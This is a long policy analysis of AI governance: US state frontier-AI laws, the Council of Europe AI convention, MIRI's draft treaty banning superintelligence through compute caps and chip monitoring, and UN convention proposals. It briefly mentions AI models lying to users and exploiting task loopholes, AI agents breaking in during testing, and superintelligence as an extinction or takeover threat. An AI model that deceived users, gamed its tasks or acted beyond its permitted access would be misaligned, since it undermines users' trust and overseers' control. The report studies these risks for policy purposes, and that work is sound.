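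The Atlantic Council also proposes that the export-control bureau could restrict a model only on the basis of a written finding by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's office for evaluating models. Congress would receive the finding within 48 hours, and the restriction would expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it. An expiry date would also suit a treaty, because governments that are slow to lift a restriction would have to defend it again.

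The proposal would require a finding of "broad, ongoing harm" before a suspension, which would be a poor template for frontier AI because the government would have to wait until people were being hurt. For a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, credible evidence of the ability and of a failed safeguard should be enough. More usefully, the think tank warns that companies may stop volunteering information to evaluators if it can get their models suspended. A treaty that relied on developers' disclosures would need to make the important ones compulsory.

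### The accord and the federal bill

In September 2026 the White House and several leading developers announced a voluntary accord, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies promised to adopt "robust internal controls", empower an internal team to run them, hire an external auditor and have an independent committee of the board oversee the work. These promises resemble the audit that Illinois requires, but no statute backs them.

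The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the accord but found large gaps in it. The accord does not specify who decides whether controls are robust or what happens to a company that breaks its promises. The Federal Trade Commission might treat a broken public promise as deception, but the extent of its powers is unsettled. A new developer that had not signed the accord would not be bound by it unless courts came to treat it as the industry's standard of care. Cato also objects that the accord sets duties for companies but does not limit the government, which can still use tools such as the Fable 5 order.

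In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would put similar duties into federal law. Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* lists its main parts as model documentation, risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and a uniform national standard, with duties that depend on the developer's size.

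OpenAI argued in June for a federal law built on the three state laws, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". It wants Congress to override state laws on the same risks once the federal law is in place. Under its proposal, CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release but could not block them, and a developer could release a model without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline. The company has an interest in facing one set of rules instead of fifty, and in rules that leave the final decision to developers. Its support suggests that large developers find the state template acceptable. This would make the template easier to adopt in a treaty, though it may also mean that the template requires little of them.

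Federal legislation matters for a treaty because American states cannot make treaties for the United States. Negotiators could cite California's law, but they could more easily promise foreign governments something Congress had already required.

### How little testing the laws have had

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and the state's first annual summary of incidents is due in January 2027, the month the New York and Illinois laws take effect. New York's first summary and the first Illinois audit are due in 2028, and the Illinois Senate's text put that state's first summary in 2029. European developers have had duties since August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine them until August 2026. South Korea promised companies at least a year without fines. No penalty is publicly known yet under the frontier provisions of any of these laws, so nobody knows how a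 court would interpret "catastrophic risk" or what a regulator would do about a weak framework.

China has the longest experience with requiring assessments before AI services are released. Hundreds of services have gone through its filing process since 2023, which shows that a government can impose this requirement without stopping its industry. The process is weak evidence about how to regulate catastrophic risks, because officials have mainly used it to control content.

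Legislators in New York and Illinois copied California's text before California had any results to report, so the template's spread through three states within ten months is not evidence that it works either. By contrast, the negotiators of the match, ozone and tobacco treaties could judge national laws by years of results.

The reports due from 2027 may not show whether the frameworks prevent accidents. California will publish incident data only in aggregate and without names, and its narrow definition of an incident may leave very few to count. A report with no incidents could mean that the frameworks had prevented accidents, that accidents were rare anyway, or that the law had not required anyone to report them. Legislators could learn more by requiring reports of near misses and of model weight thefts that injured nobody, and by giving independent researchers confidential access to the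 full records.

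## The Council of Europe convention: the first treaty on AI

Governments negotiated the first binding treaty on AI while the European Union was still writing its AI Act. The negotiators therefore had no results to learn from, and the EU's main concern was to keep the treaty from contradicting the Act.

The Council of Europe, which hosted the talks, is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU and best known for the European Convention on Human Rights. A committee began studying the idea of an AI treaty in 2019, and a second committee started negotiating in 2022. Hoxtell (2025) reconstructed the talks in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, written for the Global Public Policy Institute, a Berlin think tank. His account of who wanted what depends heavily on seven anonymous interviews, though press reports from the time support the main points.

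### Two texts at once

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, but EU governments did not authorise it to negotiate the convention until November 2022. Commission officials deliberately slowed the talks until then, according to Hoxtell. Serious bargaining began only in spring 2023. Negotiators finished the text in March 2024, and the Council of Europe adopted it on 17 May, four weeks before the EU adopted the AI Act.

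If the convention had conflicted with the EU's AI Act, the EU would have had to reopen the Act or stay out of the treaty. EU officials therefore wanted the EU to meet its treaty duties just by applying the Act. They succeeded, and under the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), the EU will implement the convention exclusively through the Act and other EU law. The convention also lets EU members keep applying EU rules among themselves.

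European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen celebrated the signing with the words "EU law goes global" (De La Feld, 2024, *Council of Europe, first artificial intelligence treaty drafted*). The treaty adopted some principles of the EU's AI Act, such as duties that increase with the risk and notice to people who are dealing with a machine, but not its compute threshold or fines. The EU could accept these omissions because the Act already covered foreign companies that sold AI in Europe. American CFC makers, by contrast, had needed a treaty to bind their European rivals.

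### The dispute over private companies

The Biden administration hoped that democracies would agree on how governments should use AI, partly to set themselves apart from China. But Congress had passed no general law on AI, and the president's executive order on AI applied largely to federal agencies. American negotiators therefore said from the start that they could accept binding rules only on the use of AI by public bodies and companies working for them. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported this position. The United States was an observer without a vote, yet Hoxtell found that it and the European Commission dominated the talks.

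The Commission wanted the treaty to cover private companies unless a party exempted them, while the United States wanted it to cover them only if a party chose to include them. The American version also spared the United States the embarrassment of openly exempting its companies from a human rights treaty.

The treaty text (Council of Europe, 2024) mostly follows the American version. Under Article 3, each party must apply the convention to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For all other private actors, each party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose, either by applying the treaty's main duties to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". Each party must also declare which option it has chosen, a requirement the Commission insisted on.

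Article 3 does not let any party ignore companies altogether, so Hoxtell slightly understates it in writing that the treaty excludes the private sector. But "appropriate measures" is so vague that a party could probably comply by doing very little, and a party can change its declaration at any time. The first declarations, listed in the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*), already differ. Norway will apply the main duties to companies, as will the EU through the AI Act. Ukraine chose other measures without specifying them.

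This compromise led the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan to sign the convention. President Trump has since rescinded the executive order that the American position was based on.

Companies had little reason to object to the treaty. Firms including Meta, Microsoft and IBM took part, but industry attendance dropped considerably after the July 2023 draft. American firms did not expect the treaty to bring them new rules, and European firms would be subject to the AI Act anyway.

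### National security and research

The United States wanted stricter treaty rules on national security than the EU did. Its officials argued that governments that respect human rights should not make exceptions for their security services. They also thought that a treaty covering national security uses of AI would keep out countries such as China unless they accepted real limits. EU governments regard national security as their own responsibility and had just insisted on excluding it from the AI Act, so the Commission had no mandate to include it in the treaty, and the United States gave way.

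No party has to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, and the convention does not cover national defence at all. Campaigners opposed the national security exception but obtained a clause stating the understanding that such activities will comply with international law and respect democratic institutions. The exception secured the EU's participation, but it also removed intelligence and much surveillance from the treaty, which are among the uses of AI that most threaten people's rights. The Council of the European Union has since told the Commission not to discuss national security uses when the parties meet.

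Whether to cover research caused less argument. Civil society groups wanted duties to begin when a developer designed a system, while most governments feared that this would stifle innovation. The campaigners got references to the "lifecycle" of AI systems throughout the treaty, but the governments got an exception for research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Hoxtell treats this as a minor dispute, which is fair for most AI systems, but the exception is the treaty's biggest gap for frontier AI.

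Governments also chose to draft the text in private after negotiating positions leaked. The Commission at first favoured an open process but gave in to the United States, Britain and some EU members. CAIDP, a campaign group that had worked on the treaty for two years, protested in January 2023 at its exclusion from the drafting group. Closed drafting made the talks quicker and more candid, but campaigners had little time to comment on the texts they were shown. They still won some changes, including the duty to assess effects on human rights. The tobacco campaigners had worked much more closely with delegates.

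### What a party must do

The convention has seven general principles, among them human dignity, equality, privacy and reliability. Its more practical duties come with qualifications:

| Subject | Duty of each party | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Remedies (Article 14) | Give people enough information to contest a decision made with AI, and a way to complain | Only as far as its existing international duties require remedies and its legal system allows |
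| Notice (Article 15) | Seek to ensure that people know when they are dealing with a machine | "As appropriate for the context" |
| Risk (Article 16) | Identify, assess, prevent and reduce risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and document them | Testing before first use only "where appropriate" |
| Bans (Article 16) | Assess whether certain uses need a ban or a moratorium | The treaty itself bans nothing |
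| Oversight (Article 26) | Set up an independent body with the powers, expertise and resources to oversee compliance | Each party supervises itself |
| Reporting (Article 24) | Report on how it applies the treaty to public and private actors within two years, then periodically | The parties decide the format later |

The Council of Europe and Britain's Alan Turing Institute developed a method called HUDERIA to help governments with the risk assessments. States outside the treaty can use it too. About 100 people from 30 countries attended a training course in June 2025. A shared method should make national assessments easier to compare, but parties to the treaty don't have to use it.

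The parties will meet as a Conference of the Parties, which can make recommendations and help settle disputes but cannot send inspectors or impose penalties. Courts may do more to enforce the treaty. Hoxtell expects national judges, and indirectly the European Court of Human Rights, to use it when they apply existing rights to AI, much as Dutch and Sri Lankan judges used the tobacco convention.

The final clauses are poorly suited to a fast-moving technology. An amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it, so one government can block a change. The convention has no equivalent of the ozone treaty's adjustment procedure. A party can also leave at any time on little more than three months' notice, which is less than the mine ban treaty requires.

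### Signatures, ratifications and China's absence

The convention opened for signature on 5 September 2024. By the end of June 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed, according to dated entries in the Overheid.nl database and its log of changes, *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie*. Uruguay was the only Latin American signatory, and no African state had signed.

The EU ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), after the European Parliament had consented by 455 votes to 101. Bosnia and Herzegovina followed on 28 October (Council of Europe, *Recent Changes for Treaties*, 2026). The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and had not entered into force by late November 2026. Once it has those ratifications, three months must pass, and it then enters into force on the first day of the next month.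 For example, if the fifth ratification arrived on 10 December, the treaty would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

The EU's decision to join alone makes the threshold harder to meet. The EU counts towards the five ratifications needed, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe members, because it is not a member. Its 27 member states are, but they will not ratify separately, so the three must come from the other 19 members. Fifteen of those have signed, so the threshold can still be met.

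The EU would also face a voting problem if it joined without its member states. It wants 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties, one for each member state. If all 21 signatories ratified and each of the other 20 had one vote, the EU would hold a majority, with 27 of the 47 votes. The parties have to adopt their rules of procedure by consensus, so any of them could block this arrangement. If that happens, the Council of the European Union wants the member states to join alongside the EU.

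China could not have signed the treaty, because signature was open only to Council of Europe members, the EU and the non-member states that took part in the talks, such as Canada, Israel and Japan. China, India and Russia did not take part. Once the treaty is in force, the Council of Europe can invite other states to join, but only if every party agrees. A single party could therefore keep China out, although Hoxtell describes the treaty as universally open. He also considers American ratification highly unlikely under Trump, so the treaty may bind neither of the two countries that lead in frontier AI.

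### Was a stronger treaty possible?

Thomas Schneider, the Swiss official who chaired the negotiations, argued that the rules had to be binding but flexible enough for countries with different legal systems. The Commission and many EU governments, including France and Germany, also preferred a treaty that many states would join to a stricter one with few members. General principles do not become outdated when the technology changes, and a country with no AI law can use them as a starting point. Supporters point to the Council of Europe's convention on cybercrime, which also began as a regional project and is still growing more than 20 years later. The Council of Europe recorded Seychelles as a new party in September 2026. But the AI convention contains nothing as definite as the cybercrime convention's requirement that parties make specific acts crimes.

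Campaign groups such as Access Now and AlgorithmWatch thought the treaty gave up too much and warned that it could become a declaration of principles with little binding force, since companies design and use the systems behind most of the risks. Hoxtell agrees that the exceptions for companies and national security leave gaps where rights are most at stake, though he calls the treaty "an impressive achievement" for its time.

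Events since the signing have weakened the case for flexibility. The United States obtained the concession on companies but has not ratified the treaty. A treaty that covered companies by default might have had about the same parties so far, although Britain, Canada and Japan could still ratify this one and might never have signed a stricter text. The wish to attract more countries only partly explains the national security exception. EU governments demanded it for themselves, so even a purely European treaty would probably have contained it.

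### How little of frontier AI it reaches

The convention covers AI systems based on their effect on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It sets no threshold for computing power or capability, so its definition of AI includes both a program that ranks benefit claims and the most capable model. This approach suits harms such as discrimination, where an identifiable person can challenge a decision, but a right to complain is of little use against a model that helps someone start an epidemic.

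A party could still treat such a model as a threat to the right to life and require its developer to test it before release. The treaty allows this but does not define the danger or set a standard for the tests. One party could demand months of outside testing while another accepted the developer's word, and both could claim to comply.

Training is almost entirely outside the treaty because of the research exception. In September 2026, the South Korean news site OhmyNews listed the lack of monitoring of AI research and development among the treaty's limits. The text does not define when a system is "made available for use", so a government could argue that a model a company uses only internally is still in development. The exception does not cover testing that could interfere with human rights, so the treaty might apply to incidents like the 2026 break-ins by AI agents during testing. But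 no clause obliges a developer or a government to report such an incident promptly.

Article 25 does apply to research. It requires parties to exchange useful information, "as appropriate", about AI's significant effects on rights, including risks that have arisen in research. Parties could use this duty to warn one another about dangerous test results without amending the treaty, although each would decide what to share.

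The preamble also allows for further instruments on specific issues, so willing parties could add a protocol on frontier models with its own compute threshold and a duty to test. They would have to extend the protocol to unreleased models and decide whether to cover military ones. Council of Europe protocols are usually open only to parties to the main convention, so China would probably have to join the convention first, with the consent of every party.

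## A drafted agreement to stop the development of superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out fifteen draft articles under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The proposal is far stricter than the Council of Europe's convention and mainly targets training, which the convention barely touches. The four authors, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, offer the text as an example and describe its numbers as guesses. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published a shorter conference version under the same title in July 2026.

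### The campaign for a ban

In October 2025, tens of thousands of researchers, public figures and other people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. A month earlier, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI had published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. A 2023 open letter had called only for a pause in the largest AI experiments.

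The argument for a ban begins with how developers make these models. Training adjusts billions of numbers automatically, and nobody can tell from them how the model will act in a new situation. Current models sometimes lie to users or exploit loopholes in their tasks despite their developers' efforts to prevent it. Scher and colleagues expect this problem to get harder as systems become more capable, when people might not get a second chance to correct it. Companies that see the danger continue because they expect a rival to build superintelligence anyway. A country that stopped alone would gain little, since a Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause.

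In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, 38 per cent put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10 per cent or more if AI came to outperform people at every task. According to the draft, no other industry could run such a risk. But the survey recorded opinions about something that has never happened, whereas a nuclear engineer can count how often pumps and valves fail. To support a ban, someone who accepts the 10 per cent figure must also believe that it would reduce the risk and not just move the work into secret government laboratories.

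### Defining what nobody has built

Article I forbids parties to develop or deploy superintelligence and requires them to stop everyone under their jurisdiction from doing so. It follows the first article of the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which the nuclear powers promised not to help other countries acquire nuclear weapons. The draft goes further by requiring parties to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures against those outside the agreement.

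Legislators would struggle to define superintelligence because there is no example to describe. Article II covers any AI so superhuman that "it could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". A system might meet this definition without being smarter than people at everything. The definition is also useless as a test, because the only conclusive proof that a system meets it would be the destruction of humanity.

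The draft agreement avoids this problem by presuming that anyone who breaks its training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. An inspector then has to measure computation but doesn't have to predict what the model would have become. This is sensible, although it makes the ban only as accurate as the limits.

The drafters adapted the agreement's definition of AI from a whistleblower protection bill by the American senator Chuck Grassley, and they concede that the definition may be broad enough to include spellcheckers.

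### Training limits and a worked example

The draft lets developers carry out training runs of up to 10²² FLOP freely, requires approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and bans anything larger. For further training of models that already exist when the agreement takes effect, the ban begins at 10²³.

These limits are very low by the standards of national law. The general ban begins at a tenth of the EU's threshold for its strictest duties and a hundredth of California's. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025. Companies could keep running these models and selling access to them, even though training them again would be illegal, because the draft regulates production and leaves most products alone.

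Before a training run in the middle band starts, the developer must hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only techniques on an approved list. Officials can examine the model during training and halt the run if the model shows worrying abilities.

To enforce these limits, the draft also bars anyone from keeping more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside a monitored site. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at low (8-bit) precision. The authors assume that a developer gets half of that in practice, so 16 chips deliver about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second and would take about 7.3 days to complete a run of 10²² operations. A less efficient operator might get only 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second from each chip, and the same run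 would then take 18 days.

| Training run on 16 H100s | At the draft's assumed speed | At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per chip per second |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP (approval needed above this) | 7.3 days | 18 days |
| 10²³ FLOP (ban on further training of existing models) | 73 days | 6 months |
| 10²⁴ FLOP (ban on all training) | 2 years | 5 years |

The hardware limit protects the main ban quite well, because few people would wait two years for a model that was slightly too large. But it protects the middle limit poorly, because somebody could download an existing model, train it further on 16 unmonitored chips and pass 10²³ FLOP in under eleven weeks.

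### Registering chips and finding hidden ones

Within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force, each party would have to find every group of chips above the limit and house it at a declared site. Each party would also file a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and official approval, and a broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction. Private owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

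Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to make them. Taiwan's disputed status would complicate its membership, but it already accepts nuclear inspections without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the authors suggest a similar arrangement.

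The inspectors must also find out what the registered chips are doing. Training a model requires far more communication between chips than running one, so slow cables could prevent training while still allowing models to run. Inspectors could also check power use and rerun samples of the work. If no method gives enough assurance, the chips must stay switched off. Security features inside the chips might eventually replace most visits, but the paper estimates that these will take two to five years to develop.

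A government that wanted to cheat could leave a site off the register. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 chips is hard to hide and that intelligence agencies can probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and they admit finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. At the draft's assumed speed, 100 hidden H100s could complete a forbidden run of 10²⁴ operations in about four months. With 2025 methods, the resulting model would probably be harmless, because Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level they consider dangerous. That margin would shrink as methods improved.

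To detect violations, the drafted agreement would combine many imperfect sources: sales records, electricity use, interviews with data-centre technicians, satellites, spies and whistleblowers. Parties would have to offer whistleblowers asylum. A party could also request a challenge inspection, which is a visit to a suspected site within 24 hours. But the United States and China would both have to approve each inspection, so either could block a visit to its own territory. Each would therefore depend mainly on its own intelligence service to detect violations by the other.

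### Restricting research

Better methods would weaken the limits on computation by reducing the amount needed for a given ability. The paper cites an estimate that this amount falls to a third each year. A single invention can save even more. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed to about a seventh. The draft therefore restricts research as well as training, which the paper calls "normally a bad idea" but necessary here.

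The draft agreement would restrict research on better ways to train general-purpose models, ways to train them across scattered sites, more efficient AI chips, and advances in making those chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal. A research division in the new agency would decide which restricted work to forbid and which to allow under supervision. Parties could not fund, publish or teach the forbidden work.

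To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, track their job changes and place American and Chinese auditors inside some organisations. The authors think this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred may be critical. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge.

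The restriction on research is the weakest part of the draft. Inspectors can count chips, but here they would have to judge which research is dangerous, and a better way to train a medical model may also work for a general one. The paper concedes that a few researchers with ordinary computers might escape notice. If they found a method that needed much less computing power, the limits on training would start to fail as well. Leaving research out of the agreement would hardly be safer, though, since the same discovery could then appear in a journal.

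### Government by two

An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would run the agreement by consensus. It would appoint the head of a new agency, the Coalition Technical Body, which would keep the register, coordinate inspections and propose new limits. In an emergency, the head could change a limit immediately for 30 days, after which the council would have to approve the change.

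Adjustments under the Montreal Protocol need majorities among both developed and developing countries, but under MIRI's draft, parties other than the United States and China have no vote. Even an amendment to the treaty takes effect as soon as the council agrees. MIRI says this reflects where power lies and allows quick decisions. This arrangement is realistic about the two governments whose consent matters most, but a French or Indian company would need written permission from American and Chinese inspectors for a medium-sized training run, and its own government could not change the rule.

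### Outsiders and countries that leave

Parties would normally not supply AI chips or chip-making equipment to states outside the agreement, a trade restriction on non-parties like those in the Montreal Protocol. Parties could keep and use monitored chips, which would be their main reward for joining.

Article XII of the draft goes beyond trade measures. If credible evidence shows that any state is trying to build superintelligence, parties may impose sanctions, sabotage its computers and, as a last resort, attack its data centres. Parties promise not to retaliate against a proportionate attack. The paper cites as precedents the Stuxnet computer attack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes of June 2025. It argues for writing the threat into the treaty because a clear threat deters better and the text can then set conditions on carrying it out.

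A state outside the agreement has not accepted its terms, and it may have nuclear weapons. The draft invokes the right of self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and few governments would accept that a foreign training run is one.

A party can withdraw with 12 months' notice. During that year it must send its large chip clusters and chip-making machines abroad to sites the council approves, or destroy them. This rule is meant to prevent a departing state from keeping its chips, but a government determined to build superintelligence would have little reason to hand them over before leaving. The paper acknowledges that penalties did not stop North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and suggests that the United States and China could fit each other's chip clusters with remote off switches.

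### What the draft borrows

The authors give precedents for every article, most of them from arms control:

| Part of the draft | Main precedent | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | A broad promise in the first article |
| Training limits | Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1974 | A numerical ceiling, 150 kilotons for underground nuclear tests |
| Limits below existing models | Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Ceilings that forced navies to scrap ships |
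| Register of chips | START I, 1991 | Exchange of weapon locations and site diagrams |
| Monitoring of chip factories | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 1987 | Inspectors at the gates of former missile plants |
| Checks on chip use | START I; International Atomic Energy Agency | Shared missile test data; cameras and seals |
| Intelligence gathering | Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | A promise not to obstruct the other side's satellites |
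| Challenge inspections and disputes | Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Visits to suspected sites; deadlines for explanations |
| Withdrawal | Chemical Weapons Convention; Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Exit after "extraordinary events"; one year's notice |

The draft takes very little from national AI law: Grassley's definition, a line in the EU's AI Act about whistleblowers and the example of American export controls on chips. It draws more on older American laws on other subjects, since the AI laws in force set no limits on training that it could copy. Its research limits draw on the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, whoever discovered it. It cites nuclear power stations and slaughterhouses as precedents for permanent inspectors in private buildings.

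The paper warns that a precedent shows only that governments can adopt a mechanism, not that it will succeed. The arms treaties also mostly covered weapons that governments owned and nobody else wanted, whereas companies own most chips and routinely use them for lawful work. The closest comparisons are therefore the inspections of civilian nuclear plants and chemical factories, where officials also have to distinguish permitted from forbidden work in the same building.

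### Two looser treaties

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) had already proposed a ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, with regulation starting at 10²¹. That treaty is stricter than MIRI's draft in one respect, because it forbids parties to possess or use a model above the cap as well as to train one, and so would prohibit dozens of existing models. It also bans human-level AI and superintelligence regardless of computation. It defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds people "in most or all domains", and governments could argue for years about what counts as "most".

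The 2023 treaty has much weaker enforcement. Parties would report their own hardware and promise to negotiate an inspection agency later. They would review the cap at least once a year, but the treaty doesn't restrict research. It would enter into force 60 days after the second ratification, so any two countries could bring it into force, even if neither had an AI industry. A party could leave with six months' notice and keep its chips.

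Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, compared the proposals and found thresholds for regulation ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. This range suggests nobody knows where the danger begins. Their own Conditional AI Safety Treaty leaves the threshold to national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. Above the threshold, the institutes would examine a model repeatedly during training, with access to its internal workings. If they judged the risk unacceptable, the developer's government would have to pause the work. Accredited private auditors would check security and management, and cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much computing power each customer used.

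This treaty uses a training trigger and then a capability trigger, the order that the history of modified crops supports. It also builds on national practice, since the American and British institutes have already tested models together. But it depends on tests that Scholefield and colleagues describe as immature, and they report the British institute's warning that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. The MIRI researchers would also prefer to regulate by capability, but they chose computation because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before it is trained.

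### How a ban would end

MIRI's agreement has no end date. MIRI suggests that governments might lift the limits after years of demonstrated success in controlling AI, an expert consensus on the methods, strong protection against misuse and the creation of a single, internationally monitored project. Because the council acts by consensus, either the United States or China could keep the limits in force indefinitely.

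Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined how comparable treaties end, using eight cases that cover nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, climate change and the ozone layer. None states what success would look like or ends when the parties achieve it. They mainly set rules for states that want to leave early. Such exits have been rare but important. The United States left the missile defence treaty in 2002, and many states still do not recognise North Korea's departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

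Unlike a ban on biological weapons, a treaty on AI delays something most parties hope to have eventually, so it needs a better answer to when its limit on computation should be raised. Finke compared several conditions for raising it. A fixed date is easy to verify but does not show that raising the limit is safe, and developers would spend the last years preparing to race. A period without AI accidents is weak evidence that more powerful models would be safe, and somebody who wanted to prolong the ban could cause an accident. Progress in safety research and in society's readiness tracks the risk most closely, but experts do not yet agree on how to measure it.

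He therefore recommends a first phase of five years with limits already in force. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption, and the parties would have to accept them. If they could not agree, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. It is reasonable to postpone defining safety when nobody can write a definition now. But the limits would lapse without an agreement to extend them, so a government that wanted them to end could refuse every proposal and then refuse the extension. By contrast, the Montreal negotiators made the last cut in CFCs automatic unless a large majority stopped it.

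Finke would let a party withdraw with four months' notice, a third of what MIRI's draft requires. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so parties could respond if an outsider began to catch up. He would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically catch up.

### Lost benefits and missing political will

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, could expose secrets to inspectors, and would hurt industry and financial markets. They note that existing models would remain available and that the agency could allow larger runs for safe purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars. They also argue that extinction would be worse than anything the world gave up under the agreement.

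That settles the matter only for readers who share the paper's estimate of the danger. Someone who expects AI to cure major diseases, and who puts the risk at one in a thousand, could reasonably refuse. Some AI companies hope that a short pause would be enough because AI systems could do the safety research. The paper argues that the first systems capable of this research might not be trustworthy enough to do it. This is a serious objection to relying on the companies' plan, but it does not show that the plan would fail.

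Critics also fear that a state able to track chips and researchers would abuse those powers. The paper acknowledges this risk and proposes narrow legal authority and publicity as safeguards. It argues that the alternative is worse because whoever controlled a working superintelligence might hold more power than any government has had.

The most immediate obstacle is that neither leading government wants such a treaty, as both the 2025 paper and its July 2026 conference version say. MIRI's *Summary*, an informal guide published in May 2026, replies that many policies lack support until a crisis or a shift in public opinion suddenly creates it. This is true of some treaties, including the double-hull rule after the Exxon Valdez spill, but it doesn't show that a crisis would come in time or lead to this treaty.

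MIRI also describes a gradual route. The United States and China would first renounce AI attacks on each other's critical infrastructure and begin tracking their own chips. They would then open secure lines between officials and notify each other of large training runs, and only later negotiate limits and test ways to verify them. The early steps would be useful even if the later ones never followed, because each government would be less likely to mistake a rival's training run for preparation for an attack.

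However, waiting could make the agreement harder to verify. The draft assumes that existing models cannot do much to help build superintelligence, a judgement made in August 2025, so inspectors need only watch for new training. Once models can do a large share of AI research themselves, inspectors would also have to check what every permitted model was working on, which the authors think might be impossible.

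## Proposals for a UN framework convention and for market access tied to safety

Unlike MIRI's draft agreement, which takes almost nothing from national AI law, other proposals start from the rules governments already have. Some would bring as many states as possible into a broad convention and add the details later, while others would make access to markets or chips conditional on meeting safety rules.

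### A broad convention with a few firm duties

Villalobos and Maas argue for a framework convention in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*. Under the piecemeal approach, states conclude a separate treaty on each issue, and no wider regime develops. The same AI model might help design a weapon, run a cyberattack and produce propaganda, so separate treaties on these three issues would each have to define AI and set up their own meetings. A framework convention would do this once and leave the details to protocols.

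Villalobos and Maas concede that the approach is imperfect and recommend a hybrid. The convention would have a wide scope but also contain specific duties, and the means to carry them out, on issues where states already agree.

Incident reporting is probably the best candidate for such a duty. The EU and three American states have laws that require developers to report incidents, and the United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for alerting each other. A convention could oblige each party to notify the others of a serious incident within days, and leave training thresholds and testing standards to a later protocol. The parties would still have to negotiate which incidents count, since American and European rules differ on this.

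The main risk of a framework convention is that its protocols come too late or never. The ozone negotiators took two and a half years to agree on theirs. The parties to the tobacco convention took nine years to adopt a protocol, and only about a quarter of them had joined it when it entered into force. The UN climate convention dates from 1992, but its first protocol with binding emissions cuts took effect 13 years later, in 2005, without the United States.

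A hybrid would reduce this risk, because the parties would keep their initial duties even if they never agreed on more. But the issues on which states already agree tend to be the least burdensome, and governments that had signed a convention on AI might feel less pressure to accept more demanding duties.

### What Singapore, Finland and Norway asked for

On 26 September 2026 Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly that governments should explore "a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he thought it too late to call for a halt because of superpower rivalry and the money at stake. He wanted rigorous testing before release, clear limits on what autonomous systems may do and ways to intervene when they misbehave. He also suggested an institution to set common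 technical standards, as the International Telecommunication Union and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) do in their fields. President Erdogan of Turkey also called for a common legal framework.

Five days earlier, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway had launched a joint statement. Its text, published as the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes three requests:

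- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed".

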